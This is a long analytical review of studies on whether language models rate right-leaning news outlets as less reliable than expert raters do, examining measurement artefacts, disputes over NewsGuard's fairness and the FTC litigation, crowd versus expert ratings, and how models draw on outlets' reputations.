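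The models were more likely to rate a reliable outlet as unreliable if it leaned right than if it was centrist or left-leaning. With centrist and left-leaning outlets, they tended to make the opposite mistake, rating unreliable outlets as reliable. Strictness alone cannot explain both patterns, because a strict model would reject reliable outlets of every leaning more often and accept unreliable ones less often.

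Loru and colleagues drew equal numbers from each group and kept the groups separate, so they compared reliable outlets only with other reliable outlets. This helps because right-leaning outlets may be more common among the unreliable sites in the sample than among the reliable ones, and a plain count of errors would mix up the two kinds of mistake.

The 10,000 repetitions average out the luck of which 40 outlets are drawn, but they add no outlets to a small group, so they add less certainty than a reader might expect. If a group has exactly 40 outlets, every draw contains the same 40, unless an outlet can be drawn more than once. If a model mislabels 30% of 40 outlets, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 16% to 44%. The error bars in the published chart are narrower than such an interval would be because they cover only the middle half of the draws. The main article gives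 error rates by leaning only in that chart, so the size of this gap, too, is hard to state.

Loru and colleagues asked each model for a reliability label and a political orientation label in the same answer, which may have led the models to give politics more weight when rating reliability. Wenzel Neves and colleagues avoided this by asking about only one quality per prompt. Yang and Menczer did not ask about leaning in their default prompt and still found a gap, so the double question is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Loru and colleagues' result, but it could have widened the gap they found.

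Loru and colleagues think the pattern more likely shows that the models learned to associate some right-leaning language with misinformation than that they hold partisan preferences. But it makes sense to first check whether the measurement method could have produced the gap.

### Could a stretched scale create the gap?

Yang and Menczer's score is the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1, but the numbers are not in the same units. The experts' numbers come from an aggregate described in *High level of agreement across different news domain quality ratings*. Lin and colleagues built it by statistically estimating missing ratings and then applying principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several ratings that best captures what they have in common. This procedure does not ensure that an aggregate rating of 0.6 means the same as a model's 0.6.

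Suppose a model ignores leaning completely and its ratings follow the experts' along a straight line:

model = a + b × expert

The number a shifts every rating by the same amount, so it cancels out when we compare left with right. The number b doesn't cancel out, because it stretches the scale if it is above 1 and compresses it if it is below 1. The difference between the two groups' scores is (b − 1) times the gap between the experts' averages. The table shows this difference for two invented models, using expert averages of 0.75 for the left and 0.55 for the right.

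| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average | 0.75 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Stretched model (a = −0.15, b = 1.3) | 0.825 | 0.565 | −0.26 |
| Its score: model minus experts | +0.075 | +0.015 | −0.06 |
| Compressed model (a = 0.2, b = 0.7) | 0.725 | 0.585 | −0.14 |
| Its score: model minus experts | −0.025 | +0.035 | +0.06 |

Neither model uses any information about politics, but the stretched model appears to penalize right-leaning outlets by 0.06 and the compressed model appears to favour them by the same amount. The stretched model exaggerates every difference in quality, including the average difference between the two groups.

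There are hints that some models stretch the scale. When Wenzel Neves and colleagues plotted their 47 outlets, the models' ratings were more spread out than the experts' for both factual reporting and political bias. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate how partisan television news was, then repeated the analysis with Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1. All of them agreed with human raters to a similar degree, but they differed in political orientation and in the scale and dispersion of their ratings. That task was about partisanship rather than reliability, but because models can differ in spread even when they agree with people to a similar degree, one would need to estimate b for each model separately.

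For Yang and Menczer's models, however, the moderate agreement with experts makes a stretched scale an unlikely explanation. When ratings do not fall exactly on a line, the slope of the best-fitting line is

b = correlation × (spread of the model's ratings / spread of the experts' ratings)

With a correlation of 0.5, b can exceed 1 only if the model's ratings are more than twice as spread out as the experts'. If the experts' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2, the model's would have to exceed 0.4. The largest standard deviation possible on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5, which a model would reach by rating half the outlets 0 and the other half 1. If the model's and experts' ratings were equally spread out, b would be 0.5, and a model that ignored politics would appear to favour the right by 0.10 in the example above.

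So compression seems more likely than stretching in this data, and it would hide a penalty on right-leaning outlets rather than create one. That is a reason to take the seven significant results more seriously. The argument is still rough, because the published figure of 0.5 is a rank correlation, while the formula uses a Pearson correlation, and the figure covers a different set of outlets from the political test. Fitting the line to the released ratings would show whether each model compresses or stretches its ratings.

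A model's scale can also be stretched in one part and compressed in another. For example, a model might rate all good outlets between 0.8 and 0.9 but spread the bad ones over a wider range. A single value of b would miss that, so a careful check would compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets separately at each level of expert rating.

### Could distance from the pass mark create the gap?

Loru and colleagues' test counts only right and wrong labels, so it does not depend on the units of the scale. But an outlet that barely meets NewsGuard's standard is easier to mislabel than one that meets it comfortably, so the test could mislead if one political group has more borderline outlets than the other.

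NewsGuard considers an outlet reliable if it scores at least 60 out of 100. If a model estimated each outlet's score with a random, normally distributed error whose standard deviation was 10 points, and rejected outlets it estimated below 60, it would reject an outlet with a true score of 90 about 0.1% of the time. It would reject an outlet with a true score of 70 about 16% of the time, even though NewsGuard considers both reliable.

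Now suppose, using invented proportions, that 80% of the reliable left-leaning outlets score 90 and 20% score 70, while 40% of the reliable right-leaning outlets score 90 and 60% score 70. The table shows how often the model would wrongly reject reliable outlets in each group, and what would happen with a stricter mark of 75.

| Reliable outlets | Rejected with a mark of 60 | Rejected with a mark of 75 |
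|---|---|---|
| Scoring 90 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Scoring 70 | 16% | 69% |
| Left-leaning group (80% at 90, 20% at 70) | 3% | 19% |
| Right-leaning group (40% at 90, 60% at 70) | 10% | 44% |

At a cutoff of 60, the right-leaning group has about three times as many false rejections. At 75, the gap grows to 25 percentage points. The model treats outlets with the same score identically, whatever their politics.

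This kind of strictness is plausible because GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected many reliable outlets. If outlets' distance from the pass mark explains the political pattern, these two models should show the largest differences between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Loru and colleagues' full results by model would show whether they do.

The same mechanism could explain the opposite errors on the left. An unreliable outlet with a score of 50 would pass a mark of 60 about 16% of the time, and one with a score of 20 almost never would. If unreliable left-leaning outlets tend to fall just short of the standard while unreliable right-leaning ones fall far short, models will mistakenly accept more of the left-leaning ones. *The Role of Search Engines* reports that right-leaning outlets tend to score lower on NewsGuard, which is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation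 requires right-leaning outlets to score lower within both the reliable group and the unreliable group, and a lower overall average does not prove that they do.

The worry about the pass mark is therefore more serious than the one about the stretched scale. The pass mark would produce the same two patterns that Loru and colleagues observed, and nothing in the published results suggests that it would work in the opposite direction. This effect remains a possibility until someone compares the groups' NewsGuard scores.

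### Which outlets count, and on which side

The size of any gap also depends on where researchers draw the line between left and right. Yang and Menczer drew it at two points on Robertson and colleagues' scale, zero and 0.058. If the two parties had equal numbers of users, about 112 Republicans would have shared a domain scoring 0.058 for every 100 Democrats who did. Moving the line from one point to the other reclassifies only the outlets between them, whose audiences are quite evenly mixed.

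Dividing left-leaning from right-leaning outlets near zero puts many outlets with little political content, such as local news sites, into one group or the other. Including them can hide a large gap among openly partisan outlets. If a model underrates a fifth of the right-leaning outlets by 0.10 and matches the experts' ratings for the rest, the average difference for the group is only −0.02. A comparison limited to strongly partisan outlets might find a gap five times as large.

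Local outlets could also create a gap between left and right. If models rated local stations in Republican areas lower than local newspapers in Democratic areas, because their training data contained less about those stations or because they rated newspapers above television in general, the test would record this as a political difference. Loru and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using NewsGuard's orientation labels, which include a separate centre group, and by studying only outlets with a national or international focus. The two studies therefore compare different kinds of left- and right-leaning outlets, and there is no reason to expect gaps of the same size.

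Missing ratings also complicate the comparison, because a model's average excludes any outlet it reports not knowing. If a model disagrees with experts mostly about obscure right-leaning sites, its gap will be larger if it rates those sites than if it skips them. This alone could explain part of the difference between GPT-4 and the smaller models. Comparing all nine models only on the outlets they all rated would remove the problem, but would exclude most of the obscure sites.

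Guesses about unfamiliar sites have a more predictable effect. If a model gives 0.5 to every site it does not recognise, its ratings of those sites are an extreme case of a compressed scale, with b equal to zero. Since experts rate right-leaning outlets lower on average, this constant guess will look generous to those outlets. But if the model gives unfamiliar sites low ratings and the right-leaning group contains more of them, the guesses may have the opposite effect.

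### Comparing outlets that experts rate equally

All these problems have a similar remedy, which is to compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same expert rating. For ratings on a scale, a regression does this:

model = a + b × expert + c × right

Here "right" is 1 for a right-leaning outlet and 0 for a left-leaning one. The regression estimates b from the data, whereas subtraction assumes that b is 1. The coefficient c is the difference between the model's ratings of a right-leaning and a left-leaning outlet that experts rate the same. If c were −0.05, the model would rate the right-leaning outlet 0.05 lower. Researchers could use the full leaning score instead of two groups, which would avoid having to choose a cutoff between left and right. They could also add the outlet's popularity and whether it is local or national to the regression.

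When models label outlets as reliable or unreliable, the equivalent test compares error rates among outlets with similar NewsGuard scores. If models label as unreliable 20% of the left-leaning outlets that score between 70 and 80, but 35% of the right-leaning outlets in the same range, distance from the pass mark cannot explain the difference.

Regression has a weakness too, because expert ratings are noisy measures of an outlet's quality. The noise makes the regression underestimate b, so it corrects too little for the real difference in quality between the groups. Some of that difference then ends up in c and looks like a political penalty. MBFC's and NewsGuard's ratings have a correlation of 0.81, which suggests that very roughly a fifth of the variation in a single rater's scores is noise. An aggregate of six lists should contain less noise.

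A hypothetical example shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose a model marks right-leaning outlets down by 0.05 and otherwise follows true quality with a slope of 0.6. Suppose also that right-leaning outlets are 0.20 lower in true quality on average, and that a fifth of the variation in expert ratings within each group is noise.

| Method | Apparent effect of leaning right |
|---|---|
| True effect | −0.05 |
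| Model's rating minus experts' rating | +0.03 |
| Regression on expert rating and leaning | −0.074 |

Subtracting expert scores from the model's makes the model appear to slightly favor right-leaning outlets, while regression exaggerates the penalty against them. If a model uses a narrower range of scores than the experts do, as these models probably do, the two methods err in opposite directions and the true effect lies between their estimates, provided that the experts are not politically biased. Publishing both estimates would therefore be more informative than publishing only one.

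Yang and Menczer reported only the comparison by subtraction. Wenzel Neves and colleagues had both expert ratings and leaning labels, but calculated correlations instead of fitting this regression. Their sample, with 18 right-leaning outlets across two countries, would also have been too small to detect a modest effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* covers newer models but reports a raw gap. So the evidence that models rate right-leaning outlets lower than experts do still comes mainly from models released in 2024 and early 2025. For those models, the direction of Yang and Menczer's result is probably right, since compression would have worked against it, but its size is uncertain. The pass mark could account for much of Loru and colleagues' result.

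## Are the expert ratings themselves fair to right-leaning outlets?

The experts' ratings are probably fair in broad outline, because ordinary people of both parties also trust mainstream outlets more than fringe ones. The case is weaker for well-known outlets, because Republicans and experts disagree about them. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing one group's opinions with another's, rather than from counting the outlets' errors. The question matters because the gaps are measured against the experts' ratings. If experts rate right-leaning outlets 5 points too low, a model that matches them exactly will also rate those outlets 5 points too low, but it will show no gap.

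### The critics' averages

The critics' main statistics come from the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative watchdog. It averaged the NewsGuard scores of left- and right-leaning outlets, using AllSides' classifications. According to the Washington Examiner's *Media 'watchdog' grades with heavy left-wing bias*, outlets classed as left or lean left averaged 91 out of 100. Those classed as right or lean right, including Fox News, the *Daily Wire* and the *New York Post*, averaged 66. The gap was similar a year earlier. *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard*, a hostile response from ConWebWatch, quotes an earlier average of 93 for the left, 27 points higher than for the right.

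These are raw gaps, so they would show bias only if the outlets on the two sides were equally reliable. To suggest that NewsGuard is lenient with the left, the MRC cites one case, in which a reporter at *USA Today*, which the MRC counts as a leftist outlet, fabricated sources. The case shows that an outlet can have a serious failure and still score high, but a single scandal doesn't show how often an outlet gets things wrong, or whether NewsGuard would have treated a conservative newspaper more harshly.

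A breakdown of the scores by criterion would help explain the gap. An outlet that fails all four of NewsGuard's disclosure tests loses 25 points, which is as large as the gap the MRC reported. The right-leaning outlets' average of 66 could therefore reflect poor disclosure, false stories or both. If these outlets lost points mostly for disclosure, critics could fairly say that the scores exaggerate the difference in accuracy. If they lost points mostly for false content, the question would be whether NewsGuard had judged those stories correctly.

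The MRC has made a similar case against Ad Fontes. The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying to Influence What News Sites You Visit* also questions founder Vanessa Otero's claim that the company's three reviewers agree on a score 99% of the time. That agreement is less surprising and less informative than it sounds, because the reviewers discuss and adjust their scores before averaging them. Ad Fontes points out in *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* that *The Young Turks*, a left-wing show, had criticized it too.

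### NewsGuard's reply

NewsGuard answers the averages with pairs of outlets. In NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company notes that Fox News outscores MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* outscores the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* outscores *Daily Kos*. The right-leaning outlet wins each time. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* relays several scores that the *Wall Street Journal* cited in early 2026:

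| Outlet | Leaning | NewsGuard score |
|---|---|---|
| *National Review* | Right | 92.5 |
| CNN | Left | 80 |
| Fox News | Right | 69.5 |
| MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) | Left | 49.5 |
| Newsmax | Right | 20 |

These scores show that NewsGuard doesn't simply fail conservative outlets and pass liberal ones, but it could still be penalizing conservative outlets by a smaller amount. Suppose left-leaning outlets average 91 and right-leaning outlets 66, as the MRC found, and scores on each side have a standard deviation of 20 points. A randomly chosen right-leaning outlet would then outscore a randomly chosen left-leaning one very roughly one time in five. Twenty outlets on each side make 400 possible pairs, so NewsGuard could cite dozens in which the right-leaning outlet scored higher, whether the 25-point difference came from prejudice or from quality.

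NewsGuard also points to critics on the left. In 2023 the left-leaning site *Consortium News*, which had received low ratings, sued the company for defamation. A federal court in New York dismissed the suit in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion. NewsGuard adds that two advocacy groups published reports within a few months of each other, one claiming the ratings were biased against conservatives and the other claiming they favored conservatives. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of fairness, though, since almost any outlet with a low score has a reason to complain.

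Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, has been NewsGuard's most persistent critic. WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) quotes a Newsmax spokesman, who called Steven Brill a longtime Democratic activist and donor and said he started NewsGuard to deprive conservative media of advertising. NewsGuard attributes Newsmax's score of 20 to severe violations of basic journalistic standards, and suggests that Newsmax resents scoring below conservative rivals that compete with it for advertisers. Each side may be right about the other's motives, but to judge whether 20 is the right score, one would have to check the articles NewsGuard based it on.

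### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

Republican officials have taken up the complaint. In September 2024, the staff of a House committee said NewsGuard and similar groups steered advertising money with "an unavoidable partisan lens". That December, Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, said NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a "free pass". NewsGuard says MSNBC scored lower than Fox at the time. President Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chairman in January 2025.

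In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records back to its founding in 2018, including the data and methods behind its ratings. Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* describes this as one of 17 outstanding demands in an investigation of advertising boycotts. An advertiser may avoid any website it likes, but competing advertisers that agree to avoid the same ones may be breaking antitrust law. The FTC wanted to know whether companies had used lists of "unsafe" publishers to coordinate such a boycott. This theory doesn't depend on the lists' accuracy, since competitors could use even a fair list to collude.

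NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions. The suit also challenged a condition that the FTC had placed on the merger of two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. The condition effectively barred the merged company from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard said it had less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites, which it considered too small a share to justify an antitrust investigation.

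The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, telling the court that a settlement with three other advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had made the records unnecessary. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the settlement stops those companies from directing clients' money according to views about the "veracity of news reporting" or journalistic standards, unless the client explicitly asks. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made things worse by cutting it off from more customers. Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied a preliminary injunction, finding that NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again.

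NewsGuard appealed. The FTC responded in August that neither the withdrawn demand nor the merger settlement had caused irreparable harm (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). On October 6, 2026, judges on the federal appeals court in Washington questioned NewsGuard's lawyer on the same point (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

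The FTC has fared worse in a parallel case against Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on ads next to antisemitic posts on X. A judge blocked the FTC's demand for its records in August 2025, and the appeals court declined to lift the block in October. The FTC later withdrew the demand and promised not to issue a similar one, as Media Matters' president describes in The National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold*.

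None of these cases requires a court to decide whether NewsGuard rates conservative outlets fairly. The company argues that the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional even if its ratings were biased, and the New York court protected the ratings as opinion without having to decide whether they were correct. Congress has not settled the question either. NewsGuard says it gave two committees evidence that its ratings were apolitical and that neither investigation went further, but it wrote that account for a lawsuit.

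### The independent study of NewsGuard

Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, examined NewsGuard's whole database of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. Ratings had been fairly stable since 2022, and American sources consistently scored lower than those elsewhere. The researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub, stated in the headline of its announcement, *NewsGuard* (2025), that the study had found no bias against conservative outlets.

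The study gives a good answer to one possible complaint, that NewsGuard seeks out bad conservative sites to rate. The researchers checked by hand which American, British and German sites were missing from the database. They found that it included almost every news site with substantial traffic, and that the missing ones didn't lean systematically left or right.

The researchers confirm the gap in scores but dispute what it means. In Germany and Austria, left-leaning sources scored nearly twice as high on average as right-leaning ones, and the Complexity Science Hub describes the same pattern in the United States. The ratio was smaller in the MRC's figures, about 1.4 to 1, probably because the MRC used a short list of prominent outlets, while the full database also includes many small partisan sites. Lühring's explanation is that such sites often lack the editorial safeguards and transparency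 that NewsGuard's criteria reward.

That explanation shows that NewsGuard may be applying its rules consistently, but the rules could still measure accuracy better for one side than the other. A one-person conservative site with no corrections policy would lose points even if it published only true stories. Similar ratios in Germany and Austria are weak evidence that the rules are fair, because NewsGuard applied the same criteria there.

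The researchers also cite other work that found misinformation circulates more on the right. Some work of this kind uses NewsGuard to decide what counts as misinformation. For example, *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) judged the links in American and European politicians' tweets by the websites' NewsGuard scores, so it can't serve as independent proof that those scores are fair.

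*Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*, a 2025 conference presentation, cautions that outsiders can neither reproduce nor validate NewsGuard's ratings, and that only about a third of the sources have a left or right label. The researchers also found that dividing sites into trustworthy and untrustworthy can distort trends, such as an apparent jump after 2020 in Republicans' links to untrustworthy sites. When a popular outlet's score crosses the threshold of 60, every link to it changes category. Fox News has reportedly been on both sides of that threshold and could distort a trend on its own.

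### Agreement among professional raters

NewsGuard's ratings mostly agree with those of other experts, which suggests that it is not unusually hard on the right. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) found this agreement for the six expert lists in its aggregate.

*Social media sharing by political elites* offers a second comparison. Its researchers compiled their own database from academic and journalistic fact-checking lists, rated each site for accuracy and transparency, and compared the result with NewsGuard for 1,677 sites that appeared in both. They measured agreement on which sites were unreliable with Krippendorff's α:

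α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measured α was 0.84. If half the sites were unreliable, two raters guessing at random would disagree on about 50% of them, so an α of 0.84 would mean that the raters disagreed on about 8%, or roughly 134 sites. If most of those were right-leaning outlets that only NewsGuard had rated unreliable, the ratings could be biased despite the high α. Breaking down the disagreements by political leaning would show whether this was the case.

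These comparisons aren't fully independent. The lists draw on some of the same fact-checkers, and Jana Lasser is an author of both Lin and colleagues' study and Lühring and colleagues'. A more basic difficulty is that raters who share a prejudice will agree with each other because of it. Suppose two raters judge outlets whose true quality has a standard deviation of 15 points, and each makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 7.5. Their ratings will have a correlation of

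15² / (15² + 7.5²) = 0.80

Now let both raters unfairly take 20 points off half of the outlets, the right-leaning half, when the two halves are equally good. The penalty adds 10² = 100 to the variation that the raters have in common, and the correlation rises:

(15² + 10²) / (15² + 10² + 7.5²) ≈ 0.85

High agreement therefore makes it unlikely that NewsGuard has a bias of its own. But it is not evidence for or against a bias shared by the whole profession, which is what many conservatives allege. Testing for that requires raters from outside the profession.

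### Ratings by ordinary people

*Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) reports two surveys, of 1,010 and 970 Americans, on trust in 60 websites. These were 20 mainstream outlets, 20 hyperpartisan sites and 20 sites that published fake news. Both Democrats and Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets far more than the other two groups. The difference was smaller among Republicans, mostly because they trusted mainstream outlets less. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, all but one of the mainstream outlets scored higher than every hyperpartisan and fake news site. These balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

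The correlation is that high partly because of the choice of sites, since people easily agree that a national newspaper is more reliable than a fake news site. It also depends on how well known the sites are. When Pennycook and Rand dropped the ratings of people who didn't know a given site, the crowd became much worse at separating good sites from bad. Much of its success apparently came from people distrusting sites they had never heard of. Doing so works well on average but would penalize a small, careful outlet of either leaning.

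Giving the parties equal weight doesn't guarantee a neutral result either. Imagine two equally accurate outlets and two groups that each prefer their own side, but with Democrats more extreme in their preferences:

| | Left-leaning outlet | Right-leaning outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' trust | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Republicans' trust | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Balanced average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The right-leaning outlet scores 0.2 lower in the balanced average, even though the outlets are equally good and each group favors its own side. A panel of Republicans alone would rate the right-leaning outlet higher, so a test with only Republican raters is more convincing.

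*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. The conservative accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This remained true when politically balanced groups of laypeople judged the sites' quality, and when groups of only Republicans did. The researchers found similar patterns with expert and balanced lay ratings in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

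Liberal prejudice among the raters can't easily explain the Republican-only result. But the study measured what people shared, so a few very popular bad sites could produce much of the difference. The result doesn't show that the typical right-leaning outlet deserves a low score, let alone that experts have the size of the penalty right.

Community Notes, X's system for correcting misleading posts, provides another test that doesn't rely on professional fact-checkers. Users propose notes and rate each other's, and X displays a note only if people who have usually disagreed in the past both find it helpful, so one political camp can't easily push a correction through. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats were flagged as misleading.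 They found no meaningful overrepresentation of Republicans among X's users that could explain the difference.

However, if Republicans' posts reached more people, they would attract more notes even if the two sides made false claims equally often. The posts also came from individual users, who may be more careless than the outlets they read. The result makes it more plausible that the two political sides really differ in accuracy, but it doesn't measure how accurate any outlet is.

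### Trust in well-known outlets

The public and experts agree less when the outlets are all famous. Across the 27 American outlets that Wenzel Neves and colleagues studied, MBFC's ratings broadly matched Democrats' and independents' trust, but Republicans tended to place more trust in the outlets that MBFC rated lower (a rank correlation of −0.47).

The Republican correlation of −0.47 narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. With 27 outlets, its p-value is about 0.014, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.0125 the researchers required because they were making several comparisons. The 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to −0.1, so the true correlation could be anything from weakly to strongly negative, but it is very unlikely to be near the Democrats' 0.72.

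This is compatible with Pennycook and Rand's result. Two thirds of the sites in their study were hyperpartisan or fake, and many Republicans who distrust CNN also distrust sites they have never heard of. Without the obscure sites, the ranking covers only CNN, Fox News and their competitors, and the parties disagree on it. So the public broadly agrees with the experts on which sites are junk, but not on how the major outlets rank.

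The results seem different in Germany. Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared MBFC's ratings of 20 German outlets with a survey about the outlets' quality that grouped respondents by ideology and by their attitude to mainstream media.

| German survey group | Rank correlation with MBFC |
|---|---|
| Agree with mainstream media | 0.86 |
| Liberal left | 0.83 |
| Critical of mainstream media | 0.69 |
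| Conservative left | 0.66 |
| Liberal right | 0.62 |
| Conservative right | 0.40 |
| Reject mainstream media | −0.08 |

People on the liberal right ranked the outlets much as MBFC did, with a correlation almost as high as the conservative left's. The correlation was lowest among people who reject mainstream media altogether. Being on the right doesn't by itself make people disagree with experts, though with only 20 outlets, the differences between neighboring groups mean little.

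Surveys like these can't show who is right. Republicans may distrust accurate outlets because they dislike the coverage, or Democrats may agree with MBFC because they overlook the same failings as MBFC does. Independents agreed with MBFC at least as closely as Democrats did, which is slight evidence in the experts' favor. But many independents lean toward one party, and people who trust an outlet have rarely checked its stories.

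### Direct measures of accuracy

A direct test would take random articles from outlets of each leaning and count the false statements. Newspaper researchers have long used a similar method, sending articles to the people quoted in them and asking what was wrong. In *Accuracy Matters*, Maier (2005) surveyed 4,800 news sources cited in 14 American newspapers. The sources found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. The count includes misspelled names as well as serious mistakes, and the study wasn't designed to compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, but it suggests that an outlet's reputation is a poor guide to how many small errors it makes.

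Audits of serious errors need large samples because such errors are rare. If 2% of articles on one side and 4% on the other contained a seriously false claim, researchers would need to check more than 1,100 articles per side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if the errors clustered in a few outlets. They would also need checkers whom both sides accepted, and would have to hide the outlets' names from those checkers.

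Existing ratings only partly substitute for an audit that counts false statements. MBFC counts failed fact checks, but fact-checkers don't choose claims at random. If two outlets are equally accurate but fact-checkers examine five times as many stories from one, that outlet will collect about five times as many failures. Ad Fontes comes closer to an audit because its panels score individual articles, but those scores are still judgments of reliability.

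Language models could make large audits affordable, and *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* shows both the appeal and the danger of using them this way. The researchers used GPT-4o to label segments of American television news, then trained a smaller model on those labels to score the partisanship of 408,464 episodes from 2013 to 2025. Fox News relied least on fact-based reporting and used the most inflammatory language. ABC, CBS and NBC, the broadcast networks, relied most on fact-based reporting and used the least inflammatory language, with CNN and MSNBC in between.

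This measure doesn't count errors, since a segment full of statistics can get them wrong and a segment of pure opinion can contain no false statements. The study's ranking also conflicts with NewsGuard's, which puts Fox 20 points above the former MSNBC. Both could be right because they measure different things, but the conflict means the study doesn't simply confirm the experts' ratings.

Using it to judge whether language models are fair to Fox would also be circular, because a language model did the measuring. If GPT-4o has learned to associate conservative language with unreliability, that association may lead it to find less fact-based reporting in a Fox transcript. The researchers' comparison with human raters partly guards against this. The agreement of the four other models they tried is less reassuring, since models can share the same mistake.

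## Where do the models' ratings come from?

When a model is given an outlet's name, its rating comes mostly from what it learned about the outlet in training. Models can also judge articles well by their content when researchers hide the name. It is less clear which texts the models learned outlets' reputations from, and whether the lower ratings of right-leaning outlets come from the first stage of training or from later tuning.

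### Recalling a reputation or assessing an outlet

Yang and Menczer gave nine models only the web address of each outlet, and seven of them favored left-leaning outlets compared with the experts' ratings. A political gap can therefore arise even when a model is given none of an outlet's articles to read.

The models in Loru and colleagues' study read outlets' home pages, but this helped them only a little. Random labels would score an F1 of about 0.5. Given only an outlet's web address, GPT-4o mini improved on that score about 93% as much as it did with the home page, and Gemini about 78% as much.

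The models may still have used the home page. If a model can get the right answer from either the address or the page, having both adds little. A home page also normally shows the outlet's name, so a model could rely on the outlet's reputation even though it was prompted to judge only the page's contents. To separate the effect of reputation from that of content, researchers have to change or hide the name while keeping the content the same.

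Liao and Cao changed the name. They expressed how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no" as log-odds. A log-odds of x corresponds to a probability of

1 / (1 + e^−x)

With *The New York Times* at the top of the page, the average was +6.32, or a 99.8% chance of "yes". With the *National Enquirer* above the same articles, the average was −4.59, or a 1% chance. Showing the outlet's logo instead of its name in text also produced a large range.

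They then wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same facts. Under a respected outlet's name, even the suspicious version averaged +1.58, about an 83% chance of "yes". Overall, the name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. However, the question was about the source, and an outlet's record is good evidence about that. A person who knew *The New York Times* would not change their mind about the newspaper after one badly sourced article.

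Liao and Cao also looked for where the name affects the answer within the series of layers that a language model uses to process its input. They recorded the model's internal state at one layer while it processed an article under the *Daily Mail*'s name, then copied that state into the same layer while it processed the same article under the *Enquirer*'s name. This barely changed the answer in roughly the first 60% of layers, but an effect appeared at layer 19 and reversed the answer's sign by layer 21. A model from another family showed the same pattern at a similar depth. Adjusting the model's internal state along the direction associated with credibility reduced the name's advantage over the content by 41%, which is good evidence that the model uses this stored association to produce its answer.

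*Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) describes a method that asks a model questions about an outlet, based on professional fact-checkers' criteria, without giving it any articles. A simple classifier then uses the answers to rate the outlet. The method worked better for popular and American outlets, as we would expect if it depends on how much text about them was in the model's training data. New outlets provide another test, because a model can't have learned about an outlet that didn't exist when its training ended.

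Eldifrawi and colleagues adapted this method to predict MBFC's five levels of factual reporting. It got 85% of sites right. More than half of its errors were on the 30 sites that had appeared after the models' release, which made up a tenth of the dataset. The method must therefore have failed on at least three quarters of the new sites, but on no more than about 8% of the others.

Their own system, which is not given a site's name, got 95% right on the same task. Its ratings of individual articles also agreed well with those of three human annotators, with correlations from 0.82 for political bias to 0.96 for misleading headlines. To check whether the model was recognizing the sites, the researchers showed Llama 3.3 articles from 60 of them, all published after the model's release, and it could not identify the sources. The system also searches Google for evidence when it checks an article's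 claims, but the results show that models can help assess an outlet they cannot identify if researchers break the work into steps. A model that is given only an outlet's name and asked for a rating has to rely mostly on memory.

### Keywords and agents

Loru and colleagues asked each model to explain its ratings by listing keywords that justified the rating, words from the outlet's home page that had determined it, and words that summarized the page. To justify rating outlets reliable, the models often cited neutrality, transparency and factual reporting. For outlets they rated unreliable, they cited misinformation, conspiracy and bias. The words they picked from the unreliable outlets' pages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". In an earlier version of the study, "conservative" was among the five words one model picked most often from such pages.

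The models' keywords are weak evidence that political words cause the low ratings, because the prompt asked for the rating first and the keywords afterwards. A language model writes its answer in order, so if the models followed the requested format, they gave each rating before listing any keywords. The summary keywords were also similar for reliable and unreliable outlets, which suggests that both kinds of site cover much the same subjects. A word like "trump" can't distinguish between two home pages if it appears on both, though the tone around it might. The model might also select the word to fit a rating it has already given.

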